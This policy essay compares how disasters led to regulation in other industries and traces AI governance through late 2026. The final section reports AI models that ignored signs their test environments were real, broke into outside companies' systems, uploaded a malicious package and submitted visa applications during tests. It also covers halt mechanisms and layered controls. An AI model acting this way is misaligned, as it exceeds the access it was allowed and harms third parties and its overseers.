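Disasters of similar severity had different effects on politics. After earthquakes, an organised community of scientists and engineers brought proposals to Congress. No equally organised group did so after hurricanes, and debate was mostly about relief money. To change policy, an event therefore needs people who can explain what it means and what should follow, though their opponents can organise too. The Equifax breach was weak by this standard. It affected nearly half the population, but most victims never noticed a specific loss and had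 little reason to organise.

*Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, extends the comparison to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in several countries. Some governments wrote strict new rules, while others reorganised an agency or did very little, contrary to the common belief that governments automatically overreact to disasters. Much depended on how people interpreted the cause and on the institutions a country already had.

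Germany and France had the same physical evidence about reactor safety after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, but they responded differently. Within months, Germany decided to close all its reactors, while France kept its reactors running and required safety improvements. German politicians had an old plan to return to, since parliament had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002 and had postponed the closures only the year before the accident.

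### The cases side by side

The table shows the number of months from each event to the adoption of a law or rule, though enforcement often began later. For Three Mile Island, it shows the number of months until INPO opened.

| Case | Deaths or losses | Was the cause clear? | Who could be regulated | Was a proposal ready? | Months to a rule | Degree of obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Clean-up of about $1 billion | Yes | Reactor operators | No | 9 | Industry code backed by an insurer, alongside federal law |
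| Bhopal, 1984 | 2,259 immediate deaths, many later | Gas leak clear, trigger disputed | Chemical plants | Partly, in state disclosure laws | 22 for disclosure, 86 for plant safety | Law, plus an industry pledge that later gained audits |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 deaths | Material clear, culprit unknown | Laboratories holding pathogens | Partly, in the 1996 shipping rules | 9 for the main act, 15 for detailed rules | Law |
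| Blackout, 2003 | $4–10 billion in the US | Yes | Grid companies | Yes | 24 for the act, 43 for standards | Law |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 11 deaths, over 4 million barrels of oil | Yes | Offshore operators | Yes | 6 | Law, plus a voluntary industry body |
| Texas and Southwest freeze, 2011 | Over 4 million customers without power | Yes | Power plants | Only voluntary advice | 126, after a worse storm | Voluntary guideline, then law |
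| Metcalf rifle attack, 2013 | $15 million | Method clear, culprits unknown | Substation owners | No | 19 | Law |
| WannaCry, 2017 | About $8 billion worldwide | Flaw clear, responsibility spread widely | No obvious group | No | No general US law | None |
| Equifax, 2017 | Data of 147 million people | Yes | Credit bureaus, or all holders of data | Several, none agreed | No general US law, 9 in New York | Law in one state |
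| Texas winter storm, 2021 | 246 deaths | Yes | Power plants | Yes | 6 federal, 8 in Texas | Law |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | $4.4 million ransom, fuel shortages | Yes | Pipeline owners | Only voluntary guidelines | Under 1 | Law |
| Moore County shooting, 2022 | 45,000 customers without power | Method clear, culprits unknown | Substation owners | A standard to widen | No change | Existing law left as it was |

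The number of deaths explains very little. The attacks on Colonial Pipeline and the Metcalf substation killed nobody, yet they led to rules faster than Bhopal did. The location of the deaths may matter more, since the thousands killed at Bhopal were not American voters, but rules took ten years to follow the 2011 Texas freeze, even though its victims were American.

Knowing who carried out an attack also seems to matter less than one might expect. Regulators acted after the anthrax letters and the Metcalf attack without knowing who the attackers were. In both cases, they could identify a limited set of sites to protect and someone responsible for each. That is the clearest difference between most cases that led to rules and WannaCry, where a general rule would have had to cover a large part of the economy. The Equifax breach also fits this pattern if one thinks of Congress as trying to regulate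 everyone who holds personal data. New York had an easier job because it was regulating only credit bureaus.

Some rules came faster partly because regulators already had the legal power to write them. The offshore regulator took six months and the pipeline regulator less than one month, because neither had to wait for Congress. When Congress had to act, it took nine months after the anthrax letters and about two years after Bhopal and the blackout. But existing power shortens the process only if officials decide to start it, and federal officials did not do so after the 2011 freeze.

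The effect of having a proposal ready before the disaster is harder to assess. It clearly helped after Deepwater Horizon. But the nuclear operators had no such plan in March 1979 and still opened their institute within nine months, probably because they needed only one another's agreement. The blackout had the best-prepared proposal in the table and one of the longest waits. Preparation may matter most when the people who have the plan can carry it out themselves. Whether it also leads to better rules is a separate question.

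Twelve cases can't establish much, since five factors that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways. Five of the cases also overlap, because they involve the electricity grid and much the same regulators. Knowing how each case ended also makes it easy to judge a proposal "ready" when a law followed. The table can't be used to estimate how often disasters lead to rules, because it leaves out the many that have been forgotten. It is most reliable for ruling out simple claims, such as that a large enough disaster always produces a law or that regulators cannot act until they find the culprit.

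### Whether AI will get a useful warning

People who work on AI policy call an event a "warning shot" if it does real but limited harm and reveals a larger danger. Some hope a warning shot will lead to the rules that argument alone has not produced. Those who have compared this idea with past crises are generally more doubtful.

Chatham House expects a crisis to lead to lasting international rules only if the problem is undeniable and hurts all the major powers about equally. It also helps if people already trust the experts in that field and institutions exist to coordinate a response. The 2008 financial crisis met these conditions. COVID-19 did far more harm, but governments argued about where it came from, distrusted one another's experts and competed for vaccines.

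Nuclear accidents suggest that even these conditions are not enough. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, countries agreed two binding treaties, one on warning neighbours about an accident and one on helping each other afterwards. The International Atomic Energy Agency gave them somewhere to negotiate and had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects. The agency still existed in 2011, when the Fukushima accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan. One likely reason is that the 1986 treaties had already filled the obvious gap in international law that Chernobyl exposed.

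The most pessimistic analysts think a useful warning may never come. They think it would have to come early enough to act on, surprise people, make them connect the harm to AI, and turn them against developing more powerful systems. A pandemic created with AI might fail as a warning because nobody could prove the pathogen's origin and because governments would want AI's help in making vaccines. Cyberattacks could worsen so gradually that people get used to them, and each one would strengthen the case for buying AI defences.

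These analysts, however, want much more than a release standard. They want to stop companies from building AI systems more capable than people, so they count an event as a failure if the public responds by demanding better defences. Someone who wants only a rule on publishing models has less need for a backlash against AI. The anthrax letters led to controls on pathogens without turning Americans against biology, and the government spent far more on biological research afterwards.

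Proving that AI was involved is a bigger difficulty for a release standard. Suppose that a single AI system causes patient deaths in several hospitals. One hospital might blame a power cut, another a faulty software update, and a third might suspect sabotage. By the time investigators found the common cause, many people would have settled on an explanation or lost interest. After the anthrax letters, by contrast, doctors identified the material within days. Campaigners who make this argument conclude that they must explain the danger to the public beforehand, or people will not recognise that AI caused the disaster.

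Others doubt that a disaster is necessary. They argue that politicians could wait for an accident before regulating most industries because their own lives were not at risk, whereas an AI catastrophe might threaten everyone. They consider nuclear weapons a better comparison than nuclear power stations, since some leaders understood the danger of the bomb before anyone had used it. Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union both said after 1945 that they wanted nuclear disarmament but could not agree on how to carry it out.

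DNA screening is a more modest example of a rule that came without a disaster. The White House attached penalties to screening in November 2026, although nobody had carried out a mass attack with synthetic DNA. The government had known since 2002 that a virus could be built from mail-order parts, but it took 24 years to adopt this policy, which still exempts anyone who pays with private money.

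## Whether rules written in haste are worse, and whether preparation helps

It took 24 years for DNA screening to be backed by a penalty, which at least gave people time to test the software and argue about the details. Lawmakers who act in the months after a disaster have much less time, and some scholars think their laws are worse as a result. The fiercest argument is over the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on company accounts that Congress passed in July 2002, less than eight months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt.

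### Sarbanes-Oxley and the ready-made reform

Enron and the telephone company WorldCom both collapsed after publishing false accounts that their auditor had approved. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a board to inspect and discipline auditors. It also made companies pay their auditors to report on their internal controls, the procedures that stop employees from stealing money or falsifying the books.

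Four other requirements concerned how companies ran themselves. The directors who dealt with a company's auditor had to be independent of its management. Companies could no longer lend money to their executives or buy most consulting services from their auditor, and senior executives had to certify the accounts personally.

Yale law professor Roberta Romano found in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) that several of these four requirements were much older than the scandal. Congress had considered separating auditing from consulting in the 1970s, and the SEC had pursued the idea again in 1999 and 2000. After the scandal, reformers presented such proposals as a way to prevent another Enron, although Romano thought the proposals had little or nothing to do with why Enron failed.

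Researchers had already compared companies that followed some of these practices with companies that didn't. On Romano's reading, fully independent audit committees did no better than committees with an independent majority, and buying consulting from an auditor did not make the audit worse. Legislators ignored these studies. Both chambers' bills had only required companies to disclose loans to executives until senators adopted the ban as a floor amendment, without debate.

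Normally companies and accountants would have pointed out such weaknesses, but they had lost their influence because of the scandals. Between June 2001 and June 2002 the share of Americans with confidence in big business fell from 28 to 20 percent. The stock market was falling too, and congressional elections were due in November. Romano concluded that a crisis gives an opening to "the better-positioned, not the better-informed" advocates. This counts against the view that preparation produces better rules, because Congress had plenty of prepared proposals in 2002 and, if Romano is right, chose badly from them.

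Romano later called the pattern an "Iron Law". *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* argues that major American financial laws follow crises, borrow ready-made solutions that fit poorly, and are then hard to repeal. Romano (2024) measured the growth in the text of financial regulations over more than 80 years and found large, lasting increases around crises. But the length of a rulebook is a poor measure of its quality, and Romano acknowledges that it can miss changes in how strictly regulators enforce the rules. Showing that haste is the problem would also require comparing these laws with financial laws passed in calm years, which may have been just as flawed.

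### Costs that fell and benefits nobody could total

Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and could not say whether it had done more good than harm. The research gave scholars who had started with strong opinions about the law little reason to change them. The direct costs were easy to count, and they were substantial and fell hardest on small companies. It was far harder to estimate the benefits, such as frauds prevented, and the indirect costs, such as companies taking fewer risks. Financial reporting seemed to have improved, but the research could not establish that the act was the reason.

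Romano criticizes the act and John Coates, a Harvard law professor, defends it, but they are partly discussing different provisions. Romano's article concentrates on the four governance requirements and explicitly sets aside the new audit board. Coates thinks the act's two main achievements were that board and the reports on internal controls.

Before 2002, auditors largely regulated themselves. A part-time oversight body had existed since 1978, but audit firms dominated it and it had little authority. Congress replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body with public powers. Auditors can hold only two of its five seats. The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget and rules. Fees from companies and audit firms fund it.

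The board's first standard on internal controls, issued in 2004, was expensive to follow. Auditors had to walk through a company's procedures in laborious detail, even procedures that posed little risk. After loud complaints, the board replaced it in 2007 with a standard that let auditors concentrate on the main risks and rely on other people's work. In an SEC survey, most companies that responded reported savings of 25 percent or more. Coates and Srinivasan argue that Congress intended this kind of adjustment, since it gave the board power to relax its own requirements.

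*Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (Coates 2025), testimony to Congress, cites a 2005 survey in which 83 percent of large companies' finance chiefs agreed that the act had raised investors' confidence, but only 33 percent agreed that it had reduced fraud. In a 2013 survey by Congress's auditors, 80 percent of companies said the auditor's report had improved their controls. These are opinions, and finance chiefs have some reason to speak well of controls their companies have already paid for. Coates has also advised the board and, as an SEC official, helped oversee it. Corrections to published accounts are a firmer measure. They rose at first as auditors looked harder, then fell, which is consistent with companies making fewer mistakes.

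The most defensible view seems to be a middle one, that the act was drafted hastily but may still have been worth having. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, conceded that it was unevenly drafted and that Congress had not vetted it in the usual way, but thought it had improved how companies were run.

The government is still revising it. In May 2026 the SEC proposed requiring auditor reports on internal controls only for companies whose publicly held shares had been worth at least $2 billion for two consecutive years, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework* gives the SEC's estimate that about 81 percent of the roughly 6,000 companies concerned would fall below that threshold, though they account for only 6.5 percent of the value of publicly held shares. Many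 small companies are already exempt. The audit board has also survived, and in June its chair announced plans to overhaul its inspections, according to Cohn's *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (2026).

### Laws with an expiry date

Romano proposed making Congress review an emergency law later, rather than asking it to wait, because members who face an election after a scandal will do something. The law could include a sunset provision, so that it expires unless Congress renews it. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013) describes Romano's later version of the argument, which adds that legislators cannot know in advance how businesses will respond to a new law.

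Congress could review the law itself, but that would add to its workload and tie it to a fixed timetable. It could instead require the agency that enforces the law to review it every three or four years, consider the academic research and recommend whether to renew it. Romano doubted that many agencies would recommend giving up their own powers. A committee of academics, investors and industry representatives, chosen by the president and party leaders, would probably be more objective.

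A sunset provision can also end a law that almost everyone wants to keep. From 2007 a federal programme required high-risk chemical plants to have security plans against terrorism. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator's objection blocked a quick vote in the Senate, so the programme expired within days.

A lapse like this would be especially dangerous for open-weight models, because a developer that publishes weights during a gap in the law cannot take them back, whereas a chemical plant that relaxes its precautions for six months can restore them. It would be safer to set a date for the review and keep the old rule in force until a new one replaces it. But Congress could then ignore the review without consequence, which is the problem Romano wanted an expiry date to solve.

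### Pipeline rules that lasted a year

The closest precedent in cybersecurity is the first order that the Transportation Security Administration issued after the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021. The order was modest and had an expiry date. It required pipeline companies to report attacks, appoint someone whom officials could reach at any hour, and compare their practices with the agency's voluntary guidelines.

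A second directive followed in July, about ten weeks after the attack, and went much further. It required operators of the most important pipelines to adopt specific protective measures by set deadlines, including rules on passwords, software updates and multi-factor authentication, which makes users prove their identity in a second way. The multi-factor requirement addressed a real failure, since the attackers had got into Colonial's network with a stolen password for an old account that had no second check.

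Pipeline companies complained that the agency had written rules for office computers and applied them to the computers that control pumps and valves. An office worker can restart a laptop to install an update, but pipeline control computers run continuously, some are decades old, and a faulty update can stop the flow of fuel. Many operators asked the agency to approve other ways of meeting the requirements.

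The directive was due to expire after a year, so the agency had to revisit it. The version it issued in July 2022 set outcomes for companies to achieve. For example, a company had to separate its office network from its control systems so that the pipeline could keep running if attackers got into the office network. This requirement fitted the original incident fairly well, since Colonial had shut its pipeline only as a precaution. Each company proposed its own means of achieving the outcomes in a plan that the agency had to approve, and then had to test whether the plan worked.

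The agency was only partly prepared. Its existing legal power to issue orders and the guidelines it had published a decade earlier let it move quickly, but it had very few staff. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the pipeline security branch had shrunk to one employee in 2014. A branch that small could not have learned much about how control systems work at a hundred different companies. A larger, more experienced staff would plausibly have written something like the 2022 version the first time, but the agency also consulted the companies more fully in the second year, which may account for much of the improvement.

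### The drug law that was already waiting

The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 is an unusually good case for separating the effects of preparation from those of haste, because part of it was five years old when Congress passed it and part was new. In their study of the law, *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) write that scholars commonly say regulatory statutes follow tragedies. In this case, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 71 adults and 34 children in the autumn of 1937, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. No law required toxicity testing, and the manufacturer had dissolved a useful drug in a poisonous solvent without testing the mixture.

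The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had been asking for a stronger law since Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933. *Part II* of the agency's official history lists its requests, including food standards, a ban on false claims for medicines, power over cosmetics and medical devices, clearer rights to inspect factories, and control of advertising. A bill reached Congress that year and stalled. The book *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* describes a five-year fight between interest groups. After the poisonings, mothers of the dead children wrote to Roosevelt and women's organisations campaigned for the bill, according to the advocacy group ACSH. Roosevelt signed it in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths.

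The waiting bill therefore helped Congress act quickly. But the earlier bills had not contained the most important provision for drug safety, which legislators added in response to the elixir. This provision was a release standard in the sense used for AI models. A company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, and could go ahead if the agency did not object within a set period, normally 60 days.

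The provision that Congress had added in a hurry turned out well. It gave Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, the power to hold back the sedative thalidomide, which a company applied to sell in the United States in 1960. She kept asking for better safety evidence, and the company still had no approval when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects.

This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that haste makes bad law. The FDA had advantages that legislators lacked in 2002. The cause of the deaths was plain and the missing safeguard was obvious. FDA staff probably also had a very clear idea of which power was missing, because they had spent weeks tracing bottles of the elixir across the country with very little legal power to do so. They could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If the company had called it a "solution", they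 would have had no grounds to seize it.

### Ready texts and ready organisations

Drafting a law in advance and building an organisation in advance seem to help in different ways. A draft lets a legislature act before attention fades, as in 1938, but it may be mistaken, as Romano argues about 2002. An organisation with staff, data and established procedures might notice the mistake. Advocates of building an AI enforcement body in advance rely mostly on this second benefit, so their case depends largely on whether the evidence supports it.

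The FDA's experience suggests that preparation helps, and so, to a small extent, does that of the grid's standards body NERC, which wrote its rule on guarding substations in 77 days. The audit board's record is more mixed. It wrote its expensive first standard when it was only about two years old and the cheaper one after several years of inspections, so the improvement may show the value of experience. But an established body can absorb an industry's assumptions along with its knowledge. The offshore drilling regulator had staff and decades of experience before 2010, but still had no rule on the pressure test that went wrong.

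None of these comparisons isolates the effect of preparation. The elixir was a much simpler problem than accounting fraud, and there is no common scale for rating a drug law against a pipeline directive. It is reasonable to expect an experienced body to write better first drafts, but only a few suggestive cases support this.

The evidence is better on how quickly a body can correct its mistakes. The audit board replaced its standard after three years and the pipeline agency after one. Congress took eight years to permanently exempt the smallest companies from the auditor's report on controls, although the SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement for them in the meantime. Congress took more than sixty years to repeal the Glass-Steagall Act, a Depression-era banking law that Romano considers a serious mistake. For AI, where a test of dangerous capabilities can be out of date within months,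 the power to revise a standard may matter more than the quality of its first version.

Both bodies revised their rules quickly, but they did so after the regulated companies complained, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the regulators had learned something or given in. Coates and Srinivasan cite one study that helps answer this for the audit board. Doogar, Sivadasan and Solomon found that under the 2007 standard, audit fees fell on average and also matched each client's fraud risk more closely. If the board had simply given in, there would be little reason to expect the closer match. There is no comparable public evidence about pipelines, partly because companies' security plans are confidential.

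### When self-policing keeps the law away

Preparation can also backfire. If an industry sets up its own modest scheme early, the public may decide the problem is under control, and a stronger law may never pass. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) built an economic model of this possibility in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*.

The model borrows from theories of how an established company keeps a competitor out of its market. Here the public is the possible entrant and politics is the market. People who want a law have to organise, follow the issue and lobby, which takes time and money. Companies move first by deciding how far to restrain themselves, and the public then decides whether a stricter law is worth fighting for. An ordinary monopolist deters competitors by making entry unprofitable, whereas companies in this model keep the public out of politics by giving it part of what it wants.

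Suppose a strict law would prevent harm worth 100 to the public and a campaign to pass it would cost 60. With no voluntary code, the public gains 40 by campaigning, so it campaigns and gets the law. If the industry first adopts a code that prevents harm worth 45, the law would add only 55, which is less than the campaign would cost, so the public does not campaign. If the law would have cost the companies 50 and the code costs them 15, they save 35 by adopting the code.

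The public is slightly better off too, with 45 instead of 40, which is why economists do not automatically regard forestalling as a trick. But the harm prevented has fallen from 100 to 45, and the public comes out ahead only because it has avoided an expensive campaign. This also depends on the public judging the code correctly. If the code prevents harm worth 10 but people believe the figure is 45, they still will not campaign, and will end up with 10 instead of 40. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, whose members cut pollution no faster than other companies, suggests that this is a realistic danger.

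A disaster puts the issue on every front page and brings in allies, so the campaign might now cost 20. A code worth 45 would no longer stop the public from campaigning, because the law would still add 55. To prevent the campaign, the industry would have to offer a code worth more than 80. If the model is right, a weak code is most effective at delaying a law before anything has gone wrong, when an AI industry body would be acting most voluntarily.

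Maxwell and colleagues treated growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that the threat of regulation was rising. In American data on toxic chemicals, they found that companies cut their releases where membership grew. This gives some support to the claim that companies respond to political threats, but it does not show that the cuts prevented any particular law.

Experiments come closer to testing that. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) described voluntary environmental programmes to voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek tough regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. A 2017 draft had reported the effect only when nearly all companies took part. The AI industry would have trouble reaching that level of participation,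 since an American scheme without the Chinese developers of most leading open-weight models would visibly miss much of the problem.

By contrast, *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* found in two studies that when companies announced a change in their practices, public support for a law requiring it could increase, depending on people's politics. Perhaps the announcement persuades people that the problem is real, or that solving it is affordable. Using a theoretical model, the later paper *Private Politics and Public Regulation* finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays.

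In older industries, self-regulation has taken the place of federal rules in some cases but not others. The nuclear operators' institute did not stop the federal regulator from tightening its rules. But the oil industry's own safety standard took the place of a federal rule for 17 years, and NERC's unenforceable rules did the same on the grid for almost four decades.

The difference seems to be whether a public authority already had power over the companies and was willing to use it. An AI body that starts with a government backstop, or with a fixed date for enforcing its standards, would be harder to use as an excuse for delay than a purely voluntary one. It would also be harder to create before a disaster, because developers would have to accept from the start the penalties that a voluntary body might help them avoid.

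## What AI incidents changed between 2023 and December 2026

AI developers have been making voluntary safety promises since 2023, but in the United States, incidents have mostly not turned those promises into binding rules. During 2026, several leading companies admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, and the federal government in effect forced one company to withdraw a model from public use. As of December 2026, there is still no federal law on what a developer must do before releasing a model. The European Union and a few American states do have binding laws, but legislators wrote them before the break-ins.

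### Promises that followed a product launch

The first promises about releasing models followed the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, rather than an accident. On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The companies agreed to have internal and outside experts test powerful new models before release, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased weights from theft. Meta had published the weights of its Llama 2 model three days earlier, and the commitments did not prevent it from publishing the weights of its next model.

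In October 2023 Biden went further with an executive order that made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. President Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. The idea of publishing frameworks outlived Biden's order because state legislators copied it.

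### Laws that came without a disaster

In 2024 California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a dangerous model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September after strong opposition from the industry. A year later he signed S.B. 53, a lighter bill by the same state senator, which has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

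The California law makes a company's own promises enforceable, but the company still decides what to promise. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, often warns that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence. The company complies with the law by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its precautions only in general terms.

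New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and lets a state agency write some more detailed rules. A third state, Illinois, approved a law in 2026 that also requires outside audits, which legislators in California and New York had considered and dropped. Bullock doubts that the Illinois audits will be strict. The AI company pays the auditor, and the law gives no state agency explicit power to set detailed audit standards, so auditors may compete for clients by being lenient.

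The European Union's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than any of these state laws. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and under the act's timetable the European Commission could fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover from August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The act exempts open-weight models from some paperwork, but developers of those capable enough to pose a "systemic risk" must still meet these duties. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw or recall a model.

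CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison published by a Washington policy institute, found that the strictest state bills failed and that those that became law mostly required what leading developers were already doing. So AI got rules with penalties without a disaster, much as DNA screening did. But none of the three state laws lets an official block a release in advance, and companies had fought hardest against provisions that would have limited their control over their own models.

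### Mythos and an improvised ban

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model and restricted who could use it. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. Nobody had used it in an attack, but the announcement alarmed officials who had spent months trying to override state AI laws. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order that would require such models to have "been proven safe" before companies released them. Other officials considered a licensing system like the one for new drugs.

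The order Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker. It lets the government review a powerful model for national security risks for up to 30 days before launch, if the developer agrees. Fortune (2026) reported that officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly edited a draft. The review reportedly exempts American companies' open-weight models.

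On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department went much further and used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a similar model that Anthropic had released to the public. In practice this required Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone, and the company took both models offline. Bullock calls the result a "de facto licensing regime".

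This was the strongest American action against any model in the period, and officials took it because they were worried about a vulnerability, before any disaster. It was also a poor way to make a rule, because Anthropic got no due process and other developers did not learn what they would have to do to avoid the same treatment. Bullock, who takes no position on whether the decision was wise, argues that the government was apparently caught by surprise and had to rely on powers designed for other purposes. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration to complain about its "unpredictable approach".

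The June ban worked only because Anthropic hosted both models itself. A similar order could not have recalled published weights, and American export controls generally exempt published information. By November the public could use a newer Anthropic model, Fable 5.2, so the order did not become a lasting ban on such models.

### Models that broke out of their tests

In July, one of OpenAI's unreleased research models was the main driver of a break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI identified its model only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. The Next Web's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* said the incident had turned a routine safety story into a national security one in Washington.

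Two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, had already circulated a long draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Trahan had written that Mythos persuaded her to support it. On 23 July they and four colleagues introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. The new bill cut the deadline for companies to report a serious incident from 15 days to 72 hours. The bill would also have let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

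Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had ignored evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

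Meta confirmed a similar incident in August, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies, the Indian Express reported in September. Competing developers using different models had made much the same mistake within a few months, so the first breach was hard to dismiss as one company's carelessness.

OpenAI imposed the quickest changes on itself. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that frontier training runs no longer have live internet access and that a central system can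 now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It also reports that a model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

These pauses delayed OpenAI in a race with its rivals. The News International's *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify* (2026) reported that the company also postponed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. OpenAI's new precautions fit the failures well, as might be expected from the people who know the systems best. But OpenAI can relax them whenever it likes, and other companies do not have to copy them.

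### An accord and a blocked bill on the same day

By mid-September, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the autumn recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. On 14 September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether the Senate negotiators could even introduce a bill before November's elections.

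On 29 September Trump hosted AI executives for lunch at the White House and signed an accord with the heads of six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks.

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including any tendency to hack systems in unintended ways.
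2. A separate team inside the company checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

This structure is sensible, and banks have used something like it for years, but a company that ignores it faces no penalty. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". The text does not provide for this. The companies promise to meet regularly and agree on good practice, but each one supervises itself and hires its own auditor, which is the arrangement that worries Bullock in Illinois. Nuclear operators, by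 contrast, inspect and grade one another's plants through their institute.

The accord is also better suited to preventing break-ins like the summer's than to governing open weights. Controls on how a model behaves during training and use can stop it from escaping a test, but they do not determine whether a company should publish its weights afterwards.

Earlier that day, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia had asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), developers would have had to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release. They would have had 30 days to report a safety incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent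 threat to national security.

Warner's position had shifted since July, when he introduced a bill that made incident reporting voluntary. He asked for unanimous consent on the new bill, which fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, saying the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to address the patchwork of state laws, and said he was working on a separate bill about catastrophic risks with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

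There is little evidence that the accord killed Warner's bill. The bill did not yet have a number, and a request for unanimous consent is often meant to put an opponent's objection on record. The accord was more useful to Johnson, who stood outside the White House and pushed back on calls for regulation, praising the companies' "robust internal controls" instead of promising legislation. In the economic model by Maxwell and colleagues, a voluntary code works in this way, by making a law look less necessary.

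### A reporting order with no penalty

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first case arrived within days and involved an Anthropic test model. Anthropic told the State Department that the model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, one in May and the rest in August. The department had processed none of them, and nobody had broken into its systems.

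The task force responded by telling AI companies that they must report and fix such incidents. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, says the task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The task force warned that late reports "will not be tolerated", but its statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, so the order is not binding in the sense used for the older industries.

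The Trump administration made a firmer demand after harmless visa applications than it had after a break-in at another company, perhaps because the applications went to the government itself. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the demand a rare effort by this administration to exert more power over AI developers.

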